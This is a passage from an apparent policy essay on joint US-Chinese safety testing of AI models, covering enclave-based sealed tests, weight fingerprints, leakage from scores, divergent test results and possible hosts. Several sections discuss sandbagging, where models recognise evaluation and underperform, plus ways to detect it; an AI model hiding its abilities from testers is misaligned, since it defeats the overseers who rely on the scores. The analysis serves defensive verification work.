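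On a supervised visit, the testers travel to the developer and work on its machines. They can question engineers and check settings, so they learn more about both the company and the model. Sam Altman of OpenAI has pledged to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Neither company has offered this to a rival's government. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Such an agreement offers less protection if the visitor returns to a country that won't enforce it.

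An inspector can't confirm which model is running just by visiting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

The developer can send its model, and the tester its test, to a neutral data centre that neither side controls. This arrangement gives testers the most freedom. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a good test may require extra training or inspecting the model's internals, and think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre may be the better choice for such work. But the weights leave the developer's premises, and a dishonest host could copy them.

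The fourth arrangement uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. Both sides then rely on the chip more than on each other's staff. The machine can be anywhere, including a neutral data centre.

| Arrangement | What the developer reveals | What the testers reveal | Whom or what they must trust |
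| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API access | All the answers | All the questions | The developer, to run the right model and keep no questions |
| Supervised visit | Answers, and much about its staff and systems | Usually the questions, since they run on the developer's machines | The developer's machines, and the visitors' discretion |
| Neutral data centre | The weights, to the host | The questions, to the host | The host |
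| Enclave | The agreed result | The agreed result | The chip, its maker and the approved code |

The best choice depends on the test. An API is good enough for mild questions about a released model. Hacking tests, which take a lot of elicitation, are better run during a visit or at a neutral site. The enclave suits a fixed list of dangerous questions, such as a biology test, for a closed model.

### A sealed test, step by step

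Suppose an American developer has an unreleased model, and Shanghai AI Lab has 100 secret questions about growing viruses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) and *Double Blind Evals* both propose running such a test in an enclave. With a check on the model's identity that Scher and Thiergart describe, the procedure could go like this:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, which accepts questions in the right format but has no real model behind it. The laboratory uses it to write and debug its test.

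2. The developer puts its weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string as the model's fingerprint. The laboratory does the same with its questions, so that it can't swap them later.

3. Both sides read the program that will run the test. It should load the model, ask the questions, score the answers and release one number. When both approve it, they record its fingerprint too.

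4. The machine loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that only the chip holds. This signed statement is the attestation. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they approved.

5. Only now do the developer and the laboratory send in the encrypted weights and questions, over connections that end inside the enclave. The machine's owner sees scrambled data.

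6. The program computes the fingerprint of the weights it has received and stops if it differs from the published one. If it matches, the test begins.

7. The enclave releases the agreed total, signed together with the three fingerprints, and erases everything else. *Attestable Audits* would post the result in a public registry.

8. When the developer releases the model, the laboratory compares the fingerprint of the released version with the one from the test.

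The fingerprint commits the developer to one exact file without revealing any of it. The developer runs the weights, W, through a hash function, H, and publishes the result, h = H(W). A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes about half the bits of h. Computing h from W is easy, but as far as anyone knows, it is practically impossible to work out W from h or to build a second model with the same h.

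Multiple-choice questions can be scored with an answer key, but a written laboratory plan needs a judge. Since no human can look inside the enclave, a second model there could do the scoring. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which covers a different use of enclaves, has a second model monitor and reword the main models' output. The second model comes from a different vendor to avoid bias. In a US-Chinese test, both sides would have to approve the judge, and each would probably distrust a model that only the other could inspect.

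The developer also has to approve a test whose questions it can't read. This is acceptable if the questions are plain text, because the approved program controls what information leaves. An agent test is riskier because it comes with software for the model to use or attack. The developer would want proof that this software can't reach the weights or open an outside connection.

### How much a score can reveal

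Even a perfect enclave has to release some information, though one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If the enclave releases a separate pass or fail for each of 100 questions, the results can carry up to 100 bits. If it releases only the total number of passes, there are 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so the result carries at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits.

The difference matters because either side could prepare a trick. For example, the developer might train its model to fail any question that mentions a particular virus. If it then saw separate results, it could tell from a run of failures on otherwise easy questions where the virus came up. It would learn much less from one total, because those failures would be mixed with ordinary mistakes.

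Neither kind of result puts the weights at risk. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 32 trillion bits, while 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text. The test questions are at greater risk, since a government might need only one bit to learn whether its rival is worried about a certain pathogen.

Totals become less safe when the testers can repeat the test. If the model answers the same way each time, they can run all 100 questions, then run 99 of them, and subtract one total from the other to get the result for the omitted question. Repeating this for each question reveals every result. The approved program should therefore fix the questions and the number of runs in advance. Ten totals can carry up to 67 bits, but the enclave can release just one bit if the two sides only want to know whether the model passed an agreed threshold.

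The program should also release its result at a fixed time, because the run time could reveal how long the answers were.

But testers usually want to read the answers, and that would undo most of this protection. A hundred answers of 3,000 characters each would release about 2.4 million bits, at 8 bits a character. Without the answers, though, the testers may not be able to tell a weak model from a broken set-up. A sensible compromise would be to debug the whole system first with an open-weight model and harmless questions, releasing all the output, and to restrict the output only for the secret run. Encryption still wouldn't ensure that the final score is valid.

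### What the fingerprint leaves out

A matching fingerprint shows that two sets of weights are identical. A government would also want to know the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it, because these affect its behaviour too. Weights that are harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in an agent with a web browser and a password. A developer can also change the model's behaviour by loading a small file of extra trained weights alongside the originals, which leaves the main fingerprint unchanged.

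The fingerprint can also cause false alarms. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. The compressed model may behave almost identically to the original, but its fingerprint will be completely different. Further training also changes the fingerprint, so a strict rule would require a new test after each update.

A partial remedy is to fingerprint the model together with the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Microsoft already sells something close to this on its Azure cloud, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The service runs a language model inside a protected machine and lists the approved versions of all three components in a policy that anyone can check. The list would still omit the tools and outside data that an agent encounters on the internet.

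The last step of the procedure also requires the developer's help after release, because a laboratory in Shanghai can't take the fingerprint of weights on a server in Oregon. The developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves too, on every machine that serves customers. Scher and Thiergart offer an easier check, which is to repeat some tests through the API and see whether the released model performs about as well as the tested one.

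This check can detect only large differences. If the model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly in the enclave, chance alone could easily shift its score by ten points on a second set of equally difficult questions. A score of 32 would therefore not show that anything had changed, but a score of 75 would be strong evidence that something had. The laboratory should use ordinary mathematics or coding questions, because the developer will see them and its filters might block anything about viruses.

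A fingerprint also can't show that the developer submitted its best model. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training to confirm that it produced the tested weights, which would give the verifier far more access than the test requires. They also suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that a country is using much more capable models than it has declared, but warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, might be hard to spot.

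### Chips that one side designed

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip that signs it can be trusted. The experimental system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, with each company's own attestation technology. Both companies are American. Shanghai AI Lab would have to believe that neither had built in a hidden way to read its questions or sign a false statement, whether by choice or on the US government's orders. An American developer would have the same worry about sending its weights to a Chinese chip.

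Running the test on both an American and a Chinese machine would make the result harder to forge, because someone would have to tamper with both to make them give the same false total. But the weights and the questions would then be on two machines, and a back door in either could leak them. The answers might also differ slightly without any tampering, because different chips round numbers differently.

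In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips, and say insecure chips may have to be replaced. They want researchers to develop ways to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, and to publish designs for the security features so that anyone can inspect them. The designers of nuclear information barriers reached a similar conclusion.

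Another approach is to rely less on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a group of AI machines, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would provide raw evidence of what the machines did, but someone would still have to check that the work was correct and followed the rules.

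Physical attacks are a more immediate danger. Makers of enclaves mostly designed them to protect customers from a cloud company's software and staff, but a government with a machine in its own building can open the case. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors. With an attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that an enclave is running approved code when no enclave exists. An intelligence service could presumably mount a more capable attack.

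If the machine is in one side's building, the other side has to worry about tampering. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure together. Guards and cameras from both countries would protect the enclave from physical attack, and the enclave would protect the data from the people in the building. For a test between rival states, I would not rely on the enclave or the physical security alone.

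### What works in 2026

Most of the parts exist, but they were built for a smaller scale or for less determined opponents. Fingerprinting a file is routine. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can run enclaves, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them good enough for computations of low sensitivity at limited scale. It says extremely sensitive work will need serious investment in data-centre security.

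One gap is model size. The H100 in the September experiment has 94 gigabytes of memory, but a two-trillion-parameter model needs about 4,000. The model would have to be split across at least 43 such chips, which would pass data among themselves. Each chip would need its own attestation, and every connection between chips would need protection.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that there is already a prototype test that hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the industry group MLCommons has evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside a protected Google cloud service. Hospitals have much the same problem as AI testers, since they can't release patients' data and the developers won't release their models. But rival states might try to break into each other's chips, which hospitals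 and developers aren't trying to do.

| Component | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Routine |
| Enclave on one AI chip | Works in research and in commercial services; open to physical attack |
| Secret questions put to a secret model | Prototypes and published procedures |
| Proof that the tested and released models match | Scher and Thiergart estimated one to four years in November 2024 |
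| Separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips | Designs and research |
| Cluster that two rival states guard together | A proposal |

No government has announced a trial between rivals, so there is no measured cost for one. Computing would probably be a small part of the total. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $32,000 for a week. Guards, a secure building and engineers to check the code would cost much more, and so would replacing the chips if they turned out to be unsafe.

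Some of the money may come from governments. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked Washington in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Pacing requires far more monitoring than one safety test, but some of the same hardware would serve both. Brundage and colleagues define levels of audit and want companies to start piloting the top two, which are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which is roughly the assurance a rival government would want.

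### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In their November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues place methods of this kind in a wider scheme of oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They regard the three approaches as complementary. The paper's twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, as well as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead the World Internet Conference project on joint evaluation.

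In the virus test, oversight would mean letting Chinese inspectors watch the run, read records and interview the developer's engineers. They could notice things that nobody had thought to put in the program, such as an engineer who seems nervous about a second model. But they would also see things the developer wanted to keep private, and they might miss a well-prepared deception.

A proof-based method would prove mathematically that a certain program, run on the fingerprinted weights and questions, produced a certain score. Like the zero-knowledge check on warheads, it would reveal nothing else, and it wouldn't require trusting the chip. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already provide such proofs. It can in principle, but for large models they have taken far more computing than running the model itself, so an enclave is more practical for now.

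Infrastructure-based verification builds the checks into machines and buildings. Examples include the enclave, monitoring devices and jointly guarded clusters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines special verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a mutually verified data centre for private computations. Infrastructure takes the longest to build, and the two countries would have to start before they knew whether they would ever agree to use it.

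The three approaches make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Inspectors can watch the chips for tampering, the enclave can hide the test questions from the inspectors, and a proof could check a small part of the calculation in case the chip gave false results. Shih and colleagues also stress the need for research that both sides trust. If American engineers designed the whole system, Beijing would have the same trouble trusting it as it would an American chip.

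Earlier papers had asked how one country could evaluate another's model. Scher and Thiergart divide the job into confirming that the right model is being tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. They think the developer would almost certainly have to take part but, if the hardware was secure, would not necessarily have to be honest. They expect that even the basic guarantees could take several years if today's chips have unfixable flaws.

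Without secure hardware, they would fall back on inspectors with extensive access to code. They also mention stealing the other country's model and testing it in secret, which needs no consent but would discourage further talks. For the longer term, they suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries build and trust. It could experiment freely on the weights and report only its conclusions, though both governments would need to test the bot itself.

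Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, treat model tests as one part of a much larger system. They distinguish checking the AI work that a country declares from finding the work it hides, and an enclave helps only with declared work. To find hidden projects, they rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, as well as devices that account for how a data centre's chips are used. They think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to catch a violation, but that determined states could probably get around the technical ones until research is much further along.

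A single safety test doesn't need all six. If a country has promised only to let a rival test one model, it breaks no promise by having another, but the testers can't report that they have examined the country's best model.

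## Running a test whose score both sides can believe

Even if the enclave works and both governments accept that the right model answered the right questions, they can still disagree about the score. Testers make dozens of decisions that affect a score, and few of them are visible in the final number. American and British government testers once scored the same published model more than nine points apart, although they were allies with no reason to mislead each other. If CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab saw such a gap, they would find it harder to treat it as an accident.

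### The international network's joint exercises

The best evidence on how test scores diverge comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes CAISI but no Chinese institution. Its members have published three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | The same nine |
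| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two as agents on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking, all anonymous |
| Languages | Fourteen in one of three tests | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Result | Scores up to nine points apart | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable on average | Agents passed 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks on average |

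Only the first exercise gives a clear comparison between teams. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The American margin of error was half a point, so chance was unlikely to explain the gap. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's responses. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

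If a Chinese laboratory had initially scored an American model at 89.9 percent, it might have struggled to persuade Washington that a software setting had caused the result. The three institutes found the cause only because each let the others read its code and records.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the main tests while the other members translated prompts and marked answers. Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese. In the third, Singapore ran most of the fraud and leak tests, and British, EU and Australian teams shared the hacking tests. Each of those three teams started from the same set-up and then changed different settings. These two exercises are therefore better evidence of what changes a score than of whether rival teams would get the same score.

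The scores are now out of date. GSM8K was probably already too easy to separate good models in 2024, and this year's frontier models are far more capable than any of those tested. No report of a fourth joint exercise has appeared. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network issued its first best-practice guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and that it plans to give particular attention to agents next. The newer comparisons come from national testers, such as the two scores for GLM-5.2 in July, which were less than three points apart.

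A "joint" test doesn't always produce a comparison of results. American and British testers both examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that they ran "separate but complementary tests". For biology, they published only the American results.

### What to fix before the run

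The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends preregistration, which means that testers write and approve their plan, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. The plan for an American-Chinese test would have to settle eight things:

- the exact claim;
- the set of tasks;
- the language versions;
- the tools and agent set-up;
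- whether safeguards are on or off;
- how much effort goes into elicitation;
- how to score the answers;
- what result counts as dangerous.

The wording of the claim can change the score by more than any technical setting. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The same runs could therefore produce a score of 20 percent if the claim is about a single attempt, or 89 percent if it is about an attacker who can try ten times. Real tests also produce mixed results across attempts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the third exercise, reports that one model solved 45 of 79 hacking tasks in some attempts but not in others.

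The choice of tasks had the largest effect on scores in the hacking tests. One model solved 67.5 percent of Intercode and 10.5 percent of Cybench, although both are sets of hacking puzzles. Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" that was actually called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. Another task relied on a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Someone should solve every task on the actual test machine before a model tries it.

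Translation can change a task. In the February 2025 exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) also found that models often gave different answers to the same question in different languages. When an English answer and its counterpart received different marks, the answers really did differ over 80 percent of the time. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab should therefore each run both the English and Chinese versions. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the language or the laboratory.

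Tools affect the score less directly. When testers took away an agent's Python tool, it usually found another way to run Python, and its score fell only slightly. But on Intercode, one model then used 120 times as much text as before. A laboratory with a tight limit on text would have cut off many of those attempts and recorded them as failures. Raising a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more varied, cut one model's Intercode score by 39 percent. The other model's score hardly changed, probably because other settings limited its word choices.

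Safeguards lower a capability score because a refusal is scored as a failure. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 40 percent. Without the refusals, it might score 50 percent.

Elicitation explains much of the nine-point gap in the first exercise. The test was SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. The British team gave the model basic instructions and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and scored 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, spent longer improving their instructions and scored 82.7.

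More elicitation can also inflate the score if testers tune their instructions on the same questions they use in the final run. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes and recommends using separate questions for tuning.

The testers would also have to agree on a token budget for each attempt. In 2025, Seah and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped one model on Cybench. That result may not hold for newer models. NAAIMES refers testers to later British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

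Scoring is hardest when a second model judges the answers. In the third exercise, the judge models disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while the human markers counted this as partly carrying out the task. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human markers. If one laboratory tested in English and the other in Chinese, the judge alone could create a gap between their scores.

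Human markers also disagree. In the February 2025 exercise, some answers repeated a secret password, apparently by accident. The marker for the Chinese answers counted this as a successful attack, but the marker for the English answers did not.

The scoring rules also have to distinguish unsafe behavior from technical failure. In the third exercise, an agent could fail a harmless task either by leaking someone's data or by being unable to use its tools. About 30 percent of harmless tasks in English ended in the second kind of failure, so the low pass rates don't show that agents behaved dangerously in every task they failed.

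### When 30 percent and 38 percent may be the same score

Even with identical plans, two laboratories will get slightly different scores by chance. Say each runs 200 tasks, and one model solves 60 of them in Washington (30 percent) and 76 in Shanghai (38 percent). If the two samples are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

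The eight-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. Two laboratories testing the same model in the same way would see a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time, so it may be chance. A real difference is also possible, because the 95 percent range for the true difference runs from about one point in Washington's favour to 17 in Shanghai's.

The uncertainty matters most near a danger threshold. If the two sides used Shanghai AI Lab's early-warning line of 40 percent, both scores would fall below it. But the 95 percent range extends up to about 36 percent for Washington's score and 45 percent for Shanghai's. If the whole range must be below 40 percent, the model passes in Washington and fails in Shanghai. The plan should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the score or to the top of its range.

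A joint test would normally use the same 200 tasks in both places, so the laboratories can make a better comparison by looking only at the tasks on which their results differed. For example, Washington's copy might score 30 percent overall and Shanghai's 38 percent. If Shanghai's copy solved 20 tasks that Washington's didn't, and Washington's solved only four that Shanghai's didn't, chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 500 tests. If the figures were 50 and 34, the overall scores could be the same, but chance would be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

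Using more tasks would make a true gap easier to detect. With independent samples, each laboratory would need about 550 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of eight points. Running 200 different tasks is better than running 20 tasks ten times each, because a result based on only 20 tasks would depend heavily on which ones the testers chose. Repetition reduces the randomness in each task's result, but Seah and colleagues found little benefit beyond five attempts.

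### What a clean result is worth

How much reassurance a clean result gives depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model.

Before a test, officials might put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30 percent, or 30 dangerous models in every 100 like it. This example assumes the test never raises a false alarm, so all 70 safe models pass. If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, three of them also pass, and three of the 73 clean results are wrong. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous therefore falls to 3/73, or about 4 percent. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 15 of them pass, and the chance is 15/85, or about 18 percent.

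In general, if p is the chance of danger before the test and c is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is:

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Sandbagging, or scoring below true ability, lowers c. If every dangerous model could hide its ability perfectly, c would be zero, and a clean result would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 30 percent. The two governments could also accept the same score but draw different conclusions from it. Officials who trusted the elicitation would put that chance at 4 percent, while officials who suspected sandbagging might put it at 18 percent.

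The evidence on sandbagging has become more worrying over the past year. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found that models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted. By September 2026, China's Framework 3.0 cited real incidents of sandbagging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. In December, the British institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

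### A model that holds back and a developer that cheats

A low score could mean that the model performed below its ability or that its developer submitted a weakened version. These need different checks. Confirming by fingerprint that the tested model is the one the developer sells doesn't rule out the first, because that model may still have underperformed on the test. If the developer submitted a weakened version, elicitation can't reveal the ability of the stronger model it kept.

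To check whether a model is holding back, testers can:

- Ask for the same skill in a setting that looks like ordinary work. A much better result there suggests that the model recognised the test. Testers should also read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware.
- Give it a little extra training on correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. This usually requires the weights or the developer's help.
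- Look for implausible failures. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers. A model that gets fewer than ten right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

In December 2025, UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The trial used an auditing game, in which one team prepared models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging.

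Before the test, the developer should commit to a fingerprint of its model, without yet knowing which subjects the testers have chosen, and hand over its own test results so that the testers can look for unexplained drops. After release, the testers can compare the tested and public versions, but finding a stronger hidden model would require training records, interviews or a whistleblower. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, because a company could pick the ones that make it look safe.

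A compressed copy, a software bug or the wrong message format can also weaken a model without anyone intending it, and a commercial provider may allow shorter inputs than the developer does. Before accusing anyone, the testers should check that they can reproduce some published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They should also let the developer point out mistakes in the set-up, but not choose the final questions.

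### A pilot on two open-weight models

CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could try all this on models that both can download. DeepSeek R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss would give them one Chinese and one American model.

The two laboratories could start with the ten-point gap between their Cybench scores for the DeepSeek model. Each would repeat its old Cybench test, whose tasks are already public, then adopt the other's settings one at a time: the number of attempts, the message limit, the instructions and the scoring code. This should show which settings affect the score.

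The main test would use harmless new tasks and a plan that both sides had signed:

| Decision | Pilot plan |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The laboratories' average success rates differ by less than five points |
| Tasks | 600 short problems in mathematics and programming, half from each side; 200 for practice and 400 for the final run |
| Languages | Every task in English and Chinese, with each side checking the translations |
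| Tools | The same version of Inspect, one Python tool, no internet, the same text limit |
| Safeguards | The models' own refusals left in, no added filters |
| Elicitation | Two engineers and two weeks at each laboratory, on practice tasks only; then one agreed set-up for both |
| Scoring | Automatic; the average of five attempts; people from both sides check a random tenth |
| Danger | A pretend threshold of 40 percent, applied to the top of the 95 percent range |

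Each laboratory would attempt 400 tasks five times each, in two languages and with two models, for a total of 8,000 runs. Chance has the most effect on tasks that a model solves half the time. Even if every task were like that, the standard error of the gap between the laboratories would be only √(2 × 0.25 / 5) / √400 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points. A gap of five points, more than three times the standard error, would almost certainly mean that the set-ups still differed somewhere.

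In a second round, each laboratory would drop the agreed set-up and try to get the highest score it could. NAAIMES advises that testers comparing models should always score them the same way, but may vary the instructions if the aim is to find out what a model can do. The two sides would keep the higher score, since it shows what at least one competent team could get the model to do.

The last round would measure how well the laboratories detect sandbagging. Each laboratory would prepare 20 copies of an open model and train ten of them to fail at one kind of mathematics problem. It would give the other ten harmless extra training, because unaltered copies could be identified by their published fingerprint. The other laboratory would then try to pick out the weakened copies.

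If the two sides together caught 18 of the 20 weakened copies, their catch rate would be 90 percent. But with so few copies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. If the chance of danger was 30 percent before the test, a clean result would then leave a risk of anywhere from under 1 percent to 12 percent. The actual risk could be higher, because a model that has learned on its own to hold back may be harder to catch than one that engineers trained to fail.

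## Choosing a host: two governments, a third country or an international institute

A pilot on two published models hardly needs a host. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could each run the tests at their own sites, as long as someone else withheld the final questions from both until the run. Testing an unreleased model would require a building, staff whom both sides would allow to access the weights, and a government to take responsibility for what happened there.

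An ideal host would have the approval of both governments, skilled testers of its own, a record of keeping secrets and the power to make developers give those testers access. It would also be able to start soon, because models go out of date quickly. No existing body meets all of these criteria. The ratings below are judgements, and several depend on what kind of model the host would handle.

| Host | Do both governments accept it? | Does it have testers? | Can it hold secrets? | Can it compel access? | How soon? |
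| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral dialogue | Yes, for talks | Only by borrowing them | Each side keeps its own | Each government could, at home | Now |
| Singapore | Probably, for published models | Yes | Untried between these rivals | No | Months |
| International network | China is not a member | Yes, the most experienced group | Among members | No | Months, if members invited China |
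| World AI Cooperation Organization | US acceptance very unlikely | None known | Not to an American developer's satisfaction | No | Unclear |
| United Nations bodies | China in principle; the US is hostile | Scientific advisers, but no test team | Poorly, with so many members | No | 2027 at the earliest |

### The two governments themselves

The bilateral dialogue is the only candidate backed by governments with power over the main developers. MacCarthy argues that each government is gaining a way to control which models are released in its own country. Washington used export controls to do this in June, and Beijing could easily extend its existing content reviews to cover safety. The American pre-release review is voluntary only in name, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

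A government that can block a release may still not want foreigners to see the model. Washington could tell a developer to delay a release until Chinese testers had finished, but Trump has said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

The dialogue also has no known permanent staff. As of September, Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks, so most of the suggested topics came from the American side, Xiao writes. November's understanding on military AI shows that an agreement between the leaders settles little without people to work out the details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

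Unrelated crises are the biggest danger to a bilateral host. Besides China's suspension of talks in 2022, Kimmel lists the NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the collision between an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese jet, both of which led to major cuts in contact. Moving the tests to a third country wouldn't prevent such cuts, since a government can recall its experts from Singapore as easily as from Washington, but the machines and records would still be there when the experts came back.

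### Singapore or another third country

A third country could also protect the people involved. Xiao says American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. They need to be able to disagree openly, Xiao argues, without political trouble at home or difficulty travelling afterwards. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries.

Singapore is the obvious choice of host. Its AI safety institute ran much of the international network's joint testing, and in 2025 the country hosted the conference behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities that American and Chinese scientists helped write. Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where it and Germany also called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

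However, hosting a conference is much easier than guarding an unreleased model. Singapore would have to promise both sides that its own services wouldn't look at the weights or the test questions, and keep that promise even if Washington or Beijing, with which it has important ties, asked for a copy. It also can't compel developers to provide access. It could ban untested models from its market, but that market is too small to worry a large developer much.

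Singapore is a less convenient host because American rules generally require a licence to send advanced chips there. Switzerland is not on the list of countries covered by that requirement and hosted the 2024 Geneva talks, but it took no part in the network's joint tests. Its lack of testing experience matters less if the host provides only a guarded building and the two sides bring their own testers. For a first exercise on published models, Singapore's experience matters more than Switzerland's easier chip imports.

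### The international network without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the most experience of joint testing. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union agreed to form it at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Kenya has since joined in the tests. The members first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the network's new name, like CAISI's, leaves out "safety".

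The network is meant to let government testers share methods and findings and run tests together. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, expected the institutes to specialise as well, with one perhaps studying how models work internally while another worked on biological risks. He thought developers would welcome common methods, since they don't want to arrange access differently for every government.

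China's absence stems from how the network started. Belfield describes the AI summits as having two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one focused on American allies, and the network's founders closely resemble the smaller group. China also had no official institute to send in 2024, although it had promised to create one. CnAISDA now gives the network an institute to invite, so the remaining obstacles are political.

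One obstacle to China joining the network is the information that members might share. Belfield's example is a company telling one institute that it will start training a model on 1 September. An American developer would not want a Chinese institute to learn that. But China could take part in a single exercise without becoming a member. The network could send Shanghai AI Lab the tasks and settings for testing a published model, and the lab could send back its scores without any company having to disclose its plans.

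China objects in principle to groups that leave it out, but that doesn't rule out working with the United States alone. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again called for the UN to have the central role, Xinhua reported. In the same answer, he said China was ready to continue its AI dialogue with the United States.

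### Shanghai and the United Nations

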